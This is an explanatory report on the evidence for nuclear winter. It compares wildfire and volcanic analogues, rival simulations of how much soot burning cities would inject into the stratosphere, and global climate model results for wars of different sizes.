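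The smoke's lifetime was about 150 days, compared with the 250 predicted by the standard model, probably because chemical reactions in the stratosphere destroyed the organic material that made up 98% of the smoke. Toon suggested that the cooling in a nuclear winter might likewise be somewhat shorter than models had indicated. The reactions do not directly destroy black carbon, however, so the correction should be smaller for sootier smoke. Most nuclear winter studies had left out the organic material on the assumption that it would vanish quickly, but in 2017 it survived for months.

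The Australian fires of 2019–2020 were a larger test. Khaykin, Legras and colleagues (2020), in *The 2019/20 Australian wildfires generated a persistent smoke-charged vortex*, tracked one bubble of smoke, about 1,000 kilometres wide, for more than 13 weeks. It rose about 450 metres a day at first and 200 metres a day on average. They estimated that the fires dimmed sunlight worldwide about as much as a moderate volcanic eruption does.

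Estimates of the smoke mass in the stratosphere range from 0.4 Tg (Khaykin and colleagues) to 2.1 Tg (Hirsch and Koren, *Record-breaking aerosol levels explained by smoke injection into the stratosphere*, 2021). Hirsch and Koren note that the location helped smoke reach the stratosphere, which begins at a fairly low altitude over southern Australia. In *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war* (2025), Cheung, Kushner and colleagues cite a middle estimate of 0.9 Tg of smoke with 2.5% black carbon, or about 0.02 Tg of soot. The Kuwait oil fires emitted that much soot every week, but so low in the atmosphere that it lasted only days.

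The Australian fires also provide a rare measurement of how much smoke reaches the stratosphere. The National Academies put the share at 0.28 ± 0.27, so the true value could be anywhere from a few percent to more than half. The share would probably be higher for the most intense days alone, because many of the fires never produced a thundercloud. Nuclear winter studies often assume that about 80% of the soot is not removed by rain. The Australian result neither supports this assumption for firestorms nor rules it out.

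Cheung and colleagues expect smoke from large urban fires to contain a higher share of black carbon than wildfire smoke, because such fires are short of oxygen. It should therefore rise faster, and models predict heights of 50 kilometres or more, about twice what the Canadian smoke reached. But the smoke would first have to reach the upper troposphere, and the wildfires cannot show how often a city fire would lift it that high.

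### Volcanoes and harvests

Volcanic eruptions test the later steps, from particles in the stratosphere to colder weather and poor harvests. Satellites have repeatedly observed eruptions that cooled the planet. In 1991, Pinatubo, in the Philippines, increased the mass of particles in the stratosphere at least tenfold, and the world cooled by about half a degree.

Eruptions also show how long particles stay in the stratosphere. After a tropical eruption, their mass falls by a factor of *e* (about 2.7) roughly every two years, so it takes about 4.6 years to fall to a tenth. Particles from eruptions nearer the poles usually come down sooner, because the air there is already sinking. The same should apply to smoke, which matters because most of the likely targets in a US-Russian war are far from the tropics.

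The main difference between volcanic eruptions and nuclear winter is that volcanic particles are mostly sulphate, which reflects sunlight, whereas soot absorbs it. Soot therefore blocks more light per gram. It also warms the air around it and rises, so it would probably stay up longer than volcanic particles do. Eruptions are still good evidence that a thin layer of particles in the stratosphere can cool the whole world.

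Tambora is the best-known example of damage to harvests. In Transform Defence's *Did bombing during second world war cool global temperatures?* (2018), Robock cites the eruption's "Year Without a Summer" in 1816, when crops failed and food ran short across the Northern Hemisphere. Global cooling probably averaged only about half a degree, but cold spells during the growing season did far more damage than would be expected from that average. Farmers in 1816 had no modern crop varieties or global grain trade, but they also depended less on fertiliser, fuel and distant suppliers, which a nuclear war would disrupt. Tambora caused one very bad year, while the larger nuclear winter scenarios involve several in a row.

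### The asteroid impact 66 million years ago

The best candidate for a natural event worse than nuclear winter is the impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs. An asteroid about 10 kilometres across hit what is now Mexico's Yucatán Peninsula, and roughly three-quarters of all species died out. In the 1980s the chemist Wendy Wolbach and her colleagues found soot in the thin layer of clay that marks the event around the world. They estimated the global total at about 70,000 Tg.

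Perhaps only part of that soot was in the upper air at any one time. In 2017, Charles Bardeen, Toon and colleagues simulated 15,000 Tg and found that it would have left too little light for photosynthesis for more than a year and cooled the land by up to 28 °C and the oceans by up to 11 °C. Other researchers trace the soot to oil-bearing rock at the impact site and estimate that the stratosphere held hundreds to a few thousand Tg. Dust and sulphur from the crater also blocked sunlight, so it is hard to say how much of the extinction the soot caused.

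Researchers usually assume that an all-out war between the United States and Russia would produce 150 Tg of soot, a hundredth of the amount Bardeen and colleagues simulated for the asteroid impact. The difference in darkness would be less than a hundredfold, because the first 150 Tg already blocks much of the light. RAND's study of AI and extinction also uses the impact as a comparison.

The impact is ambiguous evidence about human extinction. Some mammals, birds and crocodiles survived conditions much worse than any model of nuclear winter predicts. But very few land animals heavier than about 25 kilograms survived, and people are heavier than that. Unlike the dinosaurs, however, people can store grain and light fires.

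### Soot from a modern city

There is good observational evidence that sunlight can lift sooty smoke through the stratosphere, that particles can stay there for months or years, and that they cool the ground below. But the evidence for each comes from much less soot than a war might produce, or from other kinds of particles.

| Case | Soot | Greatest height of the smoke | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
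| Kuwait, 1991 | 0.1 Tg emitted per month | 6 km | days |
| Canada, 2017 | 0.006 Tg in the stratosphere | 23 km | about 150 days |
| Australia, 2019–20 | about 0.02 Tg in the stratosphere | about 35 km | at least three months |
| War with 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs, as modelled | 5 Tg injected | 50 km or more | years |

The modelled war involves more than 200 times as much soot as the Australian fires put into the stratosphere. This total is based on about 0.05 Tg per weapon, which Yu and colleagues describe as typical of estimates for burning cities, though no one has measured anything like it. If a bomb burns 13 square kilometres, 1.6% of the fuel becomes soot and rain leaves 80% of the soot in the air, about 300 kilograms of fuel must burn on every square metre to inject 0.05 Tg. At Toon's figure of 11 tonnes of fuel per inhabitant, that takes about 27,000 people per square kilometre, a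 density found in crowded districts in South Asia. With 21 kilograms of fuel per square metre, the top of the American range, the same fire would inject about 0.0035 Tg.

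## Simulations of burning cities: how much soot rises

The figure of 0.05 Tg of soot per Hiroshima-sized bomb comes from a calculation by the Rutgers-Colorado group, and a rival calculation by the Los Alamos group gives a very different answer. Both assume a war in which India and Pakistan each explode 50 bombs of 15 kilotons over the other's cities. The Rutgers-Colorado group expects 5 Tg of soot to reach the upper troposphere. The Los Alamos group modelled very different fires and found that they would emit about 3.7 Tg, most of which would stay low enough for rain to remove it.

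### One city, worked through

The soot injection, *M*, is the soot that a fire emits (burned area times fuel load, fraction burned and emission factor) multiplied by one more factor:

$$M = A \times F \times C \times e \times s$$

Here *s* is the share of the emitted soot that reaches the upper troposphere or the stratosphere.

Suppose a 15-kiloton bomb explodes over a district with 20,000 inhabitants per square kilometre, roughly the density of the parts of Hamburg that burned in 1943. In *Atmospheric effects and societal consequences of regional scale nuclear conflicts* (2007), Toon, Turco and colleagues assume that such a bomb burns 13 square kilometres, the area that burned at Hiroshima. With 11 tonnes of fuel per inhabitant, that area holds 220 kilograms of fuel per square metre, or 2.86 million tonnes. If all the fuel burns and about 2% of it turns into soot, the fire emits 57,000 tonnes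 of soot. Rain in the rising plume removes a fifth of the soot, which leaves about 46,000 tonnes, or 0.046 Tg. A hundred such fires would inject 4.6 Tg, close to the published 5 Tg.

Other published values give a much smaller result. Hess (2020) compares the two groups' work in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* and reports that the Rutgers-Colorado group itself halves the fuel per person for developing countries. The other low values below, all from the National Academies, are a common assumption about how much fuel burns, the average soot from burning buildings, and the share of Australian wildfire smoke that reached the stratosphere.

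| Factor | Rutgers-Colorado values | Lower values |
|---|---|---|
| Burned area | 13 km² | 13 km² |
| Fuel load | 220 kg/m² | 110 kg/m² |
| Fraction that burns | 100% | 50% |
| Soot per mass of fuel burned | 2% | 0.77% |
| Share that reaches the upper air | 80% | 28% |
| Soot injected by one city | 46,000 tonnes | 1,500 tonnes |
| Soot injected by 100 cities | 4.6 Tg | 0.15 Tg |

No input changes by more than a factor of three, but the result falls thirtyfold. The right-hand column shows how two careful groups could disagree this much without either making an absurd assumption. It isn't a best estimate, since the wildfire share is probably too low for a firestorm.

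### How much fuel a city holds

Toon and colleagues estimated fuel from population density because they had no land-use data for hundreds of foreign cities. Their figure of 11 tonnes per person comes from an inventory of the wood, petroleum products, plastics and asphalt roofing in the developed world around 1980, which totalled about 11,400 Tg for 1.1 billion people. The per-person figure is uncertain by about 4 tonnes either way.

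Land-use surveys start from buildings instead. Surveyors estimate how much fuel a typical home, shop or factory contains and how much of the ground such buildings cover. The 1991 inventory of American cities used this method and arrived at 14 to 21 kilograms per square metre. Because American cities sprawl, the gap between that figure and the 220 kilograms above does not show that the population method exaggerates tenfold. Per person, the American survey data imply 8.7 to 17 tonnes, depending on how many people lived in the surveyed zones, and the population method's 11 tonnes falls within that range.

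In San Jose, California, with 1,370 inhabitants per square kilometre, the population method gives 15 kilograms of fuel per square metre, while a survey found 9 to 13. A later version of the method, in Physics Today's *Environmental consequences of nuclear war*, adds a fixed 8 kilograms per square metre. This makes little difference in a dense centre, but it raises the San Jose estimate to 23, even further above the survey's range.

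| Place | Basis of the estimate | Fuel per square metre of ground |
|---|---|---|
| San Jose | survey | 9–13 kg |
| American cities, average | survey | 14–21 kg |
| American industrial districts | survey | 44 kg |
| Hiroshima, 1945 | later estimate | 39 kg |
| Hamburg, burned districts, 1943 | several estimates | 120–470 kg |
| Centres of three hypothetical American cities | building types | 230–630 kg |
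| Leading urban targets in India and Pakistan | population | 126–945 kg |

The two methods therefore agree fairly well where both have been tried. The main uncertainty is about dense districts, which hardly anyone has surveyed. The population method assigns as much fuel to someone in a tower block as to someone in a detached house, but Toon and colleagues note that fuel per person may be higher in the suburbs, where homes are larger. If so, a national average overstates the fuel in a city centre, unless offices, shops and warehouses make up the difference.

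The problem is worse in South Asia. With the Rutgers-Colorado group's other values, injecting 0.05 Tg of soot per bomb requires burning about 235 kilograms of fuel per square metre of ground. (The previous section gave 300 because Robock and Zambri subtract the loss to rain from a lower emission factor.) Surveys listed by the National Academies found an average of 30 kilograms of fuel per square metre of floor in homes in Kanpur, India, 19 in offices there, and 32 in offices in Islamabad. At 30 kilograms, 13 square kilometres of city would need nearly 8 square metres of floor for every square metre of ground, including streets, which is the density of a high-rise business district.

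The surveys leave out vehicles, fuel depots and most warehouses, which could add a lot of combustible material. One storeroom in Kanpur held 134 kilograms of it per square metre. Even so, the surveys suggest that 5 Tg of soot is closer to the top of the plausible range for this war than to the middle.

### How much of the fuel turns into soot

In the inventory that Toon and colleagues used, wood made up 83% of the fuel but would produce only about 40% of the soot. The rest would come from petroleum products, plastics and roofing, which the researchers assumed turn 6 to 10% of their mass into soot, compared with 1% for wood. A city's soot therefore depends heavily on a minority of its fuel, and the mix of fuels has changed since 1980.

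In measurements collected by the National Academies, forest fires turned about 0.05% of their fuel into soot, burning garbage 0.14% and burning buildings an average of 0.77%. Oil burning on the sea after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill turned 3.9 to 5.3% of its mass into soot, which supports a high value for petroleum. The 2% that the Rutgers-Colorado group uses for a whole city is 2.6 times the average for buildings. But most knowledge of urban fires comes from small experiments, often in enclosed rooms, and the results depended strongly on the fuel and the air supply.

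In 2023 Brown, Koo and Reisner of Los Alamos proposed that 2.5% of urban fuel becomes smoke of all kinds, so their estimate doesn't agree with similar figures for soot alone. In the building fires, only about a fifth of the smoke was soot, and at that proportion 2.5% smoke means about 0.5% soot.

How much of the fuel burns depends on the kind of fire. Earlier studies assumed that between 19 and 75% of a city's fuel burns, whereas a firestorm burns nearly all of it. Analysts in the 1960s worked out the conditions for a firestorm from a handful of wartime fires: at least 39 kilograms of fuel per square metre, half of the buildings on fire at once, wind below 3.6 metres per second, and a burning area of more than 1.3 square kilometres. The fuel threshold is the estimate for Hiroshima, the lowest fuel load of any known firestorm, so it may not be a physical limit. The National Academies committee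 knew of no climate study that had applied these conditions. Most studies assume that every explosion starts a mass fire, which the committee considers unlikely.

When the Hiroshima estimate of 39 kilograms per square metre is applied to the Japanese city fires of 1945, Robock and Zambri's formula gives about 0.12 Tg of soot in the stratosphere instead of their 0.5 Tg. The estimate from the sunlight measurements, roughly 0.25 Tg, lies between the two.

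### Where the Rutgers-Colorado group puts the soot

The climate simulations that use the 5 Tg also assume a starting height for the soot. Hess writes that in 2014 Mills, Toon and colleagues spread it evenly between about 9 and 13.5 kilometres over India and Pakistan. They chose this band to match simulations of the Hamburg fire and of a 2001 forest fire in Alberta, Canada. In their simulations, sunlight then lifted 60 to 70% of the soot into the stratosphere within a couple of weeks.

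Hamburg is an awkward model for South Asia because the stratosphere begins at about 11 kilometres over Hamburg but at 16 to 19 kilometres over India and Pakistan. The same plume would stop several kilometres short of it there. The climate model calculates how the soot rises further and how much of it rain removes, but the result depends on the soot starting high enough, and the group did not simulate the fires that would lift it to that starting height.

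In 2019 Toon and colleagues applied the method to a larger war, in which India uses 100 weapons against cities and Pakistan uses 150. They estimated that the fires would inject 16 to 36 Tg of soot, depending on the power of the weapons. They assumed that a firestorm burns all the fuel in the area first set alight and that a moving fire burns half of it. They also argued that moving fires may eventually burn as much fuel as firestorms and send smoke as high. If so, it matters less whether a firestorm forms.

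### The Los Alamos simulation

Jon Reisner's group at Los Alamos tried to calculate how much soot would rise, which the Rutgers-Colorado group had assumed. *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018) combined simulations of the fireball, the fire and the global climate. The fire simulation used HIGRAD-FIRETEC, a pair of linked models that calculate how a fire burns and how the air moves around it.

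According to Hess, the group had building and vegetation data for a suburb of Atlanta, Georgia, and as a weapons laboratory it was reluctant to simulate an attack on a foreign city, so it used a generic version of the suburb, 10 kilometres on each side, for all 100 targets. The simulated bomb lit 400,000 points at once, and these merged into one mass fire with strong inward winds. The group simulated 40 minutes of the fire, with and without rubble from collapsed buildings, and treated the version without rubble as the worst case.

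The fires emitted 3.7 Tg of soot, most of it below 9 kilometres, where rain removed 78% within two months. Only about 0.2 Tg, or some 6%, rose above 12 kilometres. As a check, the group also ran its climate model with 5 Tg of soot placed between 9 and 13 kilometres, and found effects similar to those in the earlier studies. Both groups use the same climate model, so almost all of their disagreement about this war is about the fires.

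The simulation turned all the carbon in the burned fuel into soot, whereas real fires turn a few percent at most. Reisner's group called this assumption an upper bound, which is true for the mass of soot but not for the height the soot reaches, because extra soot does not make the fire hotter.

The National Academies treat the assumption as equivalent to one kilogram of soot per kilogram of fuel. On that basis, 100 cities producing 3.7 Tg of soot would each burn only about 37,000 tonnes of fuel. With the Rutgers-Colorado values, injecting 0.05 Tg of soot per city takes about 3 million tonnes of fuel. The soot totals are similar, but the fuel burned differs about eightyfold, and so does the heat that lifts the smoke.

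With a 2% emission factor, the simulated fires would have emitted about 0.07 Tg of soot from all 100 cities. This is too little to matter much at any height, and the National Academies likewise expect that realistic emission factors would have made the climate effect negligible. The Los Alamos conclusion therefore looks sound for a suburb with this little fuel, but it is much less clear that it holds for a city centre.

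### The objections and the replies

Alan Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen published a critical comment in 2019. Reisner's group answered in *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019), which lists four objections to the group's modeling: too little fuel, too much wind, no heat from condensing water, and too short a run.

The most serious objection was about fuel. Robock and colleagues calculated that the simulated suburb held an average of 9.1 kilograms of fuel per square metre, and only 1.4 in the 13 square kilometres around the explosion. Every Indian and Pakistani target in their studies had more than ten times as much. In response, Reisner's group ran the simulation again with more fuel. According to Hess, raising the fuel load from about 10 to 40 kilograms per square metre doubled the soot, but raising it to 720 increased the soot only sixfold. The group's explanation is that an intense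 fire uses up oxygen faster than the wind can replace it.

This is a good reply because it challenges the emission equation. If the burned fraction falls as the fuel load rises, multiplying the two as if they were independent overstates the soot. But a shortage of oxygen only slows a fire down, and the unburned fuel can still burn later, so whether the reply holds depends on what happens after the simulation ends.

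The group defended the short simulation by arguing that most of the soot able to reach the upper atmosphere comes out early. Paper and other thin fuels burn within minutes and release a lot of heat, which rises and makes the air above more stable. Furniture and other thick fuels smoulder for hours, but their smoke stays lower.

The wartime record counts against this. The National Academies report that the Hamburg fire was most intense two to three hours after the bombing and burned for five to six hours, and that Hiroshima followed a similar course. A 40-minute simulation would have missed the peak of both. Six times the original soot is about 22 Tg, which a 2% emission factor reduces to 0.4 Tg. If the fires kept burning at that rate for six hours instead of 40 minutes, they would emit about 4 Tg. This extrapolation is crude, since no fire burns at a constant rate, but it uses the Los Alamos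 group's own limit on burning and comes close to the Rutgers-Colorado figure.

Reisner's group appears to have answered the wind objection by pointing out that its simulated surface wind was 2.4 metres per second, below the firestorm limit of 3.6. The group agreed that the effect of condensing water needed more research, but warned that the clouds it forms would also rain soot out.

The group also conceded that its simulation had not produced a firestorm. It argued that one is unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities because the buildings there are mainly concrete. The blast would knock the buildings down, and their contents would smoulder under the rubble for lack of air, leaving a ring of fire around a centre that burns poorly. Toon and colleagues' own evidence partly supports this. They found that two-thirds of the buildings in Tehran were unreinforced masonry with little wood, so most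 of the fuel would be in the contents.

The National Academies cite an estimate that rubble could reduce the early fire by up to 30 to 40% in some cases, but the rubble's later effect is unclear. The simulation also left out secondary fires, which start from broken gas pipes and damaged equipment and reportedly played a large part at Hiroshima.

In a 2019 seminar, Reisner said that his recent simulations had not produced a firestorm over Los Angeles or Chicago either, even with a 100-kiloton bomb. Robock and colleagues had objected that the group never showed that its model could produce a firestorm. The objection is fair, because if the model could not reproduce the Hiroshima firestorm, its failure to produce one in Chicago would be weak evidence that Chicago would not have one.

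### Cloud heat and fuel load

Condensing water turned out to matter a great deal for lifting the smoke. The Los Alamos simulation used dry air, so it left out the heat that condensation adds to a moist plume, and only the heat of the fireball and the fire could lift the smoke.

Without moisture, simulated firestorm plumes stop well short of the stratosphere. Rising dry air cools by about 10 °C per kilometre, while the surrounding air gets only about 6 °C colder, so a dry plume loses 4 °C of its extra warmth with every kilometre. To climb from 1 to 15 kilometres, it has to start 56 °C warmer than the air around it, and warmer still if it mixes with that air on the way. Simulated plumes are only about 20 to 30 °C warmer at 1 kilometre. The plume from a wider fire mixes less as it rises, but it would still have to start 56 °C warmer.

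The National Academies cite studies by Wagman and colleagues (2020) at the Livermore laboratory, Redfern and colleagues (2021), and Tarshish and Romps (2022) in which condensation raised the smoke by several kilometres. In air with the temperature profile that Reisner's group used, a dry plume levels off at about 5 kilometres. At 70% relative humidity, it reaches the bottom of the stratosphere, which is at 12 kilometres in that profile. Just over 50% is enough, and many cities are at least that humid for much of the year. The low plumes in the Los Alamos simulation are therefore a poor guide to how high smoke from a real firestorm would rise.

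These results apply to firestorms, however, and do not settle how much soot stays in the plume as it rises. The humidity simulations did not include the removal of soot by rain. Reisner's group is right that a wetter plume could lose more than the 20% that the Rutgers-Colorado group assumes. Losses may be modest because fresh soot repels water. In wildfire smoke, soot takes about a day to become much more absorbent, and a plume can rise in under an hour. But other material from the fire can coat the soot and speed up this change. The National Academies say there are no experimental data on how rain removes soot from nuclear fires.

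The Livermore study also found that plumes rose higher with more fuel or less wind. Weak fires sent smoke only 2 to 4 kilometres up and had a negligible effect on the climate. The effect grew as stronger fires put more smoke into the upper troposphere. Little soot reached the stratosphere when 10 kilograms of fuel burned per square metre, but a substantial share did at about 50 kilograms or more.

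Livermore's results resemble those of Los Alamos when the fuel load is suburban, and are closer to those of the Rutgers-Colorado group when it is that of a dense city centre. They also show that the factors in the emission equation are not independent. Burning more fuel makes more soot and lifts a larger share of it, so an error in the fuel load affects both quantities. The same fuel also produces a weaker plume if it burns over six hours than if it burns in one.

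### Larger weapons and larger wars

The two groups have argued mostly about 15-kiloton bombs, but a war between the United States and Russia would involve much more powerful weapons. Toon and colleagues estimate that a 150-kiloton explosion can ignite about 100 square kilometres, nearly eight times the area that burned at Hiroshima. Much of that area would be suburbs. At the average American fuel load of 14 to 21 kilograms per square metre, the whole area would hold 1.4 to 2.1 million tonnes of fuel, less than the 2.86 million in the dense district in the example above. A bomb ten times as powerful could therefore produce less soot, depending on where it fell. The average fuel load would also be below the firestorm threshold, although the city centre could exceed it.

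The usual figure for an all-out war between the United States and Russia, 150 Tg of soot, looks very high by the Rutgers-Colorado group's own values. If 1.6% of the burned fuel ends up as soot in the upper air, injecting 150 Tg requires burning about 9,100 Tg of fuel. That is four-fifths of all the flammable material the 1980 inventory counted in the developed world. At 11 tonnes per person, that much fuel corresponds to some 830 million people, but the United States and Russia together have fewer than 500 million.

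On these assumptions, burning all the fuel in both countries would inject less than 90 Tg of soot. Reaching 150 Tg would require attacks on many cities elsewhere, or considerably more than 11 tonnes of fuel per person. Both are possible, because a war could draw in Europe and China, and people own more than they did in 1980. But 150 Tg is better understood as an upper limit than as the expected result of a war between two countries.

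A much smaller amount of soot could still be serious. Reisner estimated in 2019 that attacks on at least 50 to 100 cities in a region would be needed to affect the climate significantly. A large war could easily exceed that number, so it might harm the climate even if the Los Alamos view is right.

### What would settle the dispute

Better fuel data would help most, because fuel affects both how much soot a fire makes and how high the soot rises. The National Academies recommended in 2025 that US agencies fund work to map and model urban fuel. Useful surveys would cover whole districts of likely target cities, including South Asian ones, and count building contents, cladding, vehicles and stored fuel per square metre of ground. If dense districts hold about 50 kilograms per square metre, 100 small bombs could inject only about 1 Tg of soot, even with the Rutgers-Colorado group's other values.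 If they hold more than 200, the suburban simulation is weak evidence about them.

Researchers could also burn full-size furnished concrete buildings, some standing and some collapsed, and measure how much burns and how much soot it produces. This would test the claim about rubble directly and could narrow the gap between emission factors of 0.77% and 2%. In 2019, Reisner's group was already testing whether modern building materials burn and adding soot chemistry and cloud formation to its model.

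The fire models also need testing against historical fires. A credible model should produce a firestorm at Hiroshima and Hamburg but not at Nagasaki, with roughly the right timing. The records are too poor to check smoke height closely, but good enough to check whether a model can produce a firestorm. All the groups could then simulate a fire in the same modern city for six hours or more, in moist air, with rain that removes soot.

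The amount of soot lost to rain is the hardest part to measure without a burning city. The best substitute is probably a wildfire that spreads into a town and creates its own thundercloud. Research aircraft could measure the ratio of soot to carbon monoxide in the smoke entering and leaving the cloud. Rain removes soot but hardly any carbon monoxide, so a drop in the ratio would show how much soot had been washed out.

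## Global climate simulations: how cold, how dark, for how long

Researchers simulate nuclear winter by placing a chosen mass of soot directly in a climate model's atmosphere and calculating the weather for the next ten or twenty years. In most runs, the soot's mass and starting height are assumptions based on estimates like those in the previous section. A run with 150 Tg of soot shows how that amount would affect the climate, but it is not evidence that a war would put that much in the upper air.

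### From a soot mass to a temperature

Today's climate models divide the world into boxes, as the three-dimensional models of the 1980s did, but they reach higher into the atmosphere and can simulate decades. In *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts*, Robock, Oman and colleagues (2007) used ModelE, a NASA model with 23 atmospheric layers reaching up to 80 kilometres. They put 5 Tg of soot into the upper troposphere on 15 May, in one column of boxes over Pakistan. They ran three ten-year simulations and compared the average with a 30-year run without soot.

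The model then calculates how much sunlight the soot absorbs, how far self-lofting carries it, where winds spread it and how much of it rain removes. In these runs the soot rose to near the top of the stratosphere. The model also calculates temperature and rainfall under the dimmer sunlight. The surface cools until the heat it loses matches the heat it gains, while snow and sea ice spread and reflect more of the remaining light.

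Physicists understand very well how sunlight passes through air. According to the National Academies, almost all the uncertainty about the dimming comes from the smoke's mass, the size of its particles, and how much light they absorb or scatter.

### The main simulations

In the 5 Tg runs, the sunlight absorbed at the surface, averaged over the globe, fell by up to 15 watts per square metre, compared with a peak loss of about 4 after the Pinatubo eruption. The simulated world was 1.25 °C colder for several years and still 0.5 °C colder after ten. Rainfall dropped by about 10%.

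Robock, Oman and Stenchikov (2007) modelled larger wars in a second paper, *Nuclear winter revisited with a modern climate model and current nuclear arsenals*, with 50 or 150 Tg of smoke spread over the United States and Russia. With 150 Tg, the surface lost up to 100 watts per square metre, or about 60% of the sunlight it normally absorbs. That is very dim, but much brighter than the darkest TTAPS scenarios. Global temperature fell by 7 to 8 °C, compared with about 5 °C at the depth of the last ice age, and rainfall fell by 45%. Summers were more than 20 °C colder over large parts of North America and more than 30 °C colder over much of Eurasia. The daily minimum stayed below freezing for over a year in Iowa and over two years in Ukraine.

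*Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (Mills, Toon and colleagues, 2014) repeated the 5 Tg case in WACCM, an American model that also simulates stratospheric chemistry. *Nuclear winter responses to nuclear war between the United States and Russia* (Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues, 2019) repeated the 150 Tg case in the same model and compared the result with the older ModelE run. The table also includes a newer Canadian study, discussed below. "Soot lifetime" means the time it takes for the mass of soot to drop to 37% of its starting value.

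| Study | Model | Soot (Tg) | Global cooling | Soot lifetime | Duration of the cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robock and colleagues, 2007 | ModelE | 5 | 1.25 °C at peak | 6 years | 0.5 °C left after 10 years |
| Robock and colleagues, 2007 | ModelE | 50 | about 3.5 °C at peak | 5.5 years | at least 10 years |
| Robock and colleagues, 2007 | ModelE | 150 | 7–8 °C at peak | 4.6 years | 4 °C left after 10 years |
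| Mills and colleagues, 2014 | WACCM | 5 | 1.6 °C at peak | 8.7 years | more than 25 years |
| Coupe and colleagues, 2019 | WACCM | 150 | more than 8 °C at peak | shorter than in ModelE | severe for at least the first few years |
| Cheung and colleagues, 2025 | CanESM5 | 12–24 | 0.2–0.6 °C on average in years 6–15 | 3.3–3.7 years above 15 km | close to 20 years |

The two 150 Tg results agree well, even though WACCM has a finer grid, simulates particle growth and removes the smoke faster. Coupe and colleagues found that WACCM cooled more than ModelE in the first few years, but both models produce severe cooling, so the result does not depend on the details of one model.

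However, the comparison is less exact than it looks, because the "smoke" in the 150 Tg ModelE run was a mixture of soot, other smoke and dust, while Coupe and colleagues describe their 150 Tg as black carbon. The mixture had an absorption cross-section of 2.0 square metres per gram, against 6.2 for the pure soot in the 5 Tg run, so it absorbed about as much light as 48 Tg of pure soot would. If ModelE is right, much less than 150 Tg of pure soot might be enough for severe cooling. This partly offsets the earlier finding that 150 Tg is an upper limit for a war between two countries.

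The effects on the Southern Hemisphere matter most for extinction. Soot from a northern war typically peaks over the southern middle and high latitudes after about two years, and is spread almost evenly between the hemispheres within three. Distance from the war therefore delays the dimming but does not prevent it. The sea protects southern land better than distance does, because it limits the cooling. In WACCM, 5 Tg of soot cooled southern and tropical land by 0.5 to 1.5 °C, and land between 30 and 60 degrees north by 1.5 to 5 °C in summer and 2 to 8 °C in winter.

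### Why cooling does not keep pace with soot

The National Academies suggest, as a rule of thumb for small injections, that each teragram of soot cools the world by up to about 0.27 °C. At that rate, 150 Tg would cool it by 40 °C, about five times what the models show.

Cooling increases less than proportionally with the amount of smoke, mainly because soot can only absorb light that other soot has let through. In ModelE, tripling the smoke from 50 to 150 Tg roughly doubled the cooling. If pure soot covered the globe evenly and the sun were overhead, the first 50 Tg would absorb 46% of the direct light, the next 50 Tg another 25%, and the 50 Tg after that another 13%.

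The amount of soot also affects how long it stays up. In ModelE the lifetime was 3.6 years for 1 Tg, 6 years for 5 Tg, 5.5 years for 50 Tg and 4.6 years for 150 Tg. The 5 Tg case is not strictly comparable with the larger ones because its soot was darker and started closer to the equator. A small amount of soot heats the air weakly and does not rise as far. With a very large amount, the upper soot shades the soot below, so the average height is also lower. Below a few tens of teragrams, doubling the soot could therefore more than double the long-term cooling.

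### The Canadian simulations

Few researchers had studied a war between the United States and Russia that produced between 5 and 50 Tg of soot before Cheung and colleagues did in December 2025. This range matters because the previous section's arithmetic makes a few tens of teragrams easier to justify than 150. Cheung and colleagues used CanESM5, a Canadian model not previously applied to nuclear war. They simulated the release of 12, 16, 20 or 24 Tg of soot into the upper troposphere above the two countries in the first week of January, then ran the model for 20 years. They ran the 20 Tg case 15 times and each of the others three times.

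More than two-thirds of the soot was gone within a year, versus less than a third in comparable studies of other soot masses. At most 2.0 of the 12 Tg, and 5.2 of the 24 Tg, was above 15 kilometres at any one time. Long-term cooling was correspondingly modest. In years 6 to 15 the world was on average 0.17 °C colder with 12 Tg and 0.62 °C colder with 24 Tg, so doubling the soot more than tripled the cooling. Regional effects were larger, with European winters in the 20 Tg runs still 2 to 3 °C colder than normal in those years.

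Interpolating roughly between the older runs gives a peak cooling of about 2 °C for 12 Tg of soot and 3 °C for 24 Tg. CanESM5 gives much less cooling, even allowing for the difference between a peak and a later average. But its soot has a similar effect per teragram while it remains in the atmosphere. Each teragram cut the sunlight reaching the ground by about 1.6 to 3.6 watts per square metre, depending on the period, compared with the National Academies' average of 2.7 for older models. The models differ mainly in how much soot survives the first year. In the amount of soot that stayed in the atmosphere, the 24 Tg run resembles an older 5 Tg run, and its long-term cooling is close to the 0.5 °C that ModelE gives for 5 Tg after a decade.

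#### A warm first summer

In the first two months, parts of the northern continents cooled by up to about 8 °C with 20 Tg, as expected. Then, in the first summer, some land became warmer than normal, by 3 to 5 °C around Tibet, 2 to 3 °C in western North America and southern Greenland, and 1 to 2 °C in northern Africa. The global average that summer was 0.36 °C above normal with 12 Tg and about 0.1 °C below normal with 24 Tg. By the end of the year the cooling had returned.

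Cheung and colleagues attribute the warming to soot that was still fairly low in the atmosphere. The air heated by the soot sent more infrared radiation down to the ground. It also made the atmosphere more stable, so the ground lost less heat to rising air and evaporation. This stability also suppressed rain, which stayed below normal throughout. The warm summer would probably not help farmers, because most of the warming was in dry regions that are not major croplands. It could also make wildfires more likely.

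Robock reviewed Cheung and colleagues' paper for the journal and asked for major revisions. In the public discussion on the journal's page, he objected that they had not explained the warming or the short lifetime of the soot. He suggested that a weaker monsoon might have produced fewer clouds, as in an earlier study of a volcanic eruption. A second, anonymous reviewer pointed out that the ground lost about twice as much sunlight as it gained in infrared, and suspected a change in the winds. The reviewer also doubted that three runs were enough to show how the response scales with soot. This criticism is fair for the comparison between 12 and 24 Tg, but it applies less to the warming itself, which is statistically significant in the 15 runs with 20 Tg.

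The researchers replied in April 2026. As of 20 October, the journal's page showed no final version, so the study remains a preprint.

#### How much weight the Canadian result can bear

Several simplifications in CanESM5 could make the soot disappear too fast. The model's top is at about 1 millibar, a little under 50 kilometres up, and its layers in the stratosphere are thick, which may limit how far soot can rise. It also treats all soot as water-absorbing from the start, which helps rain remove it, although this may matter little if fresh soot becomes absorbent within a day or so. The model has no stratospheric chemistry and does not let particles stick together. It became unstable above about 40 Tg, so it cannot repeat the 150 Tg case.

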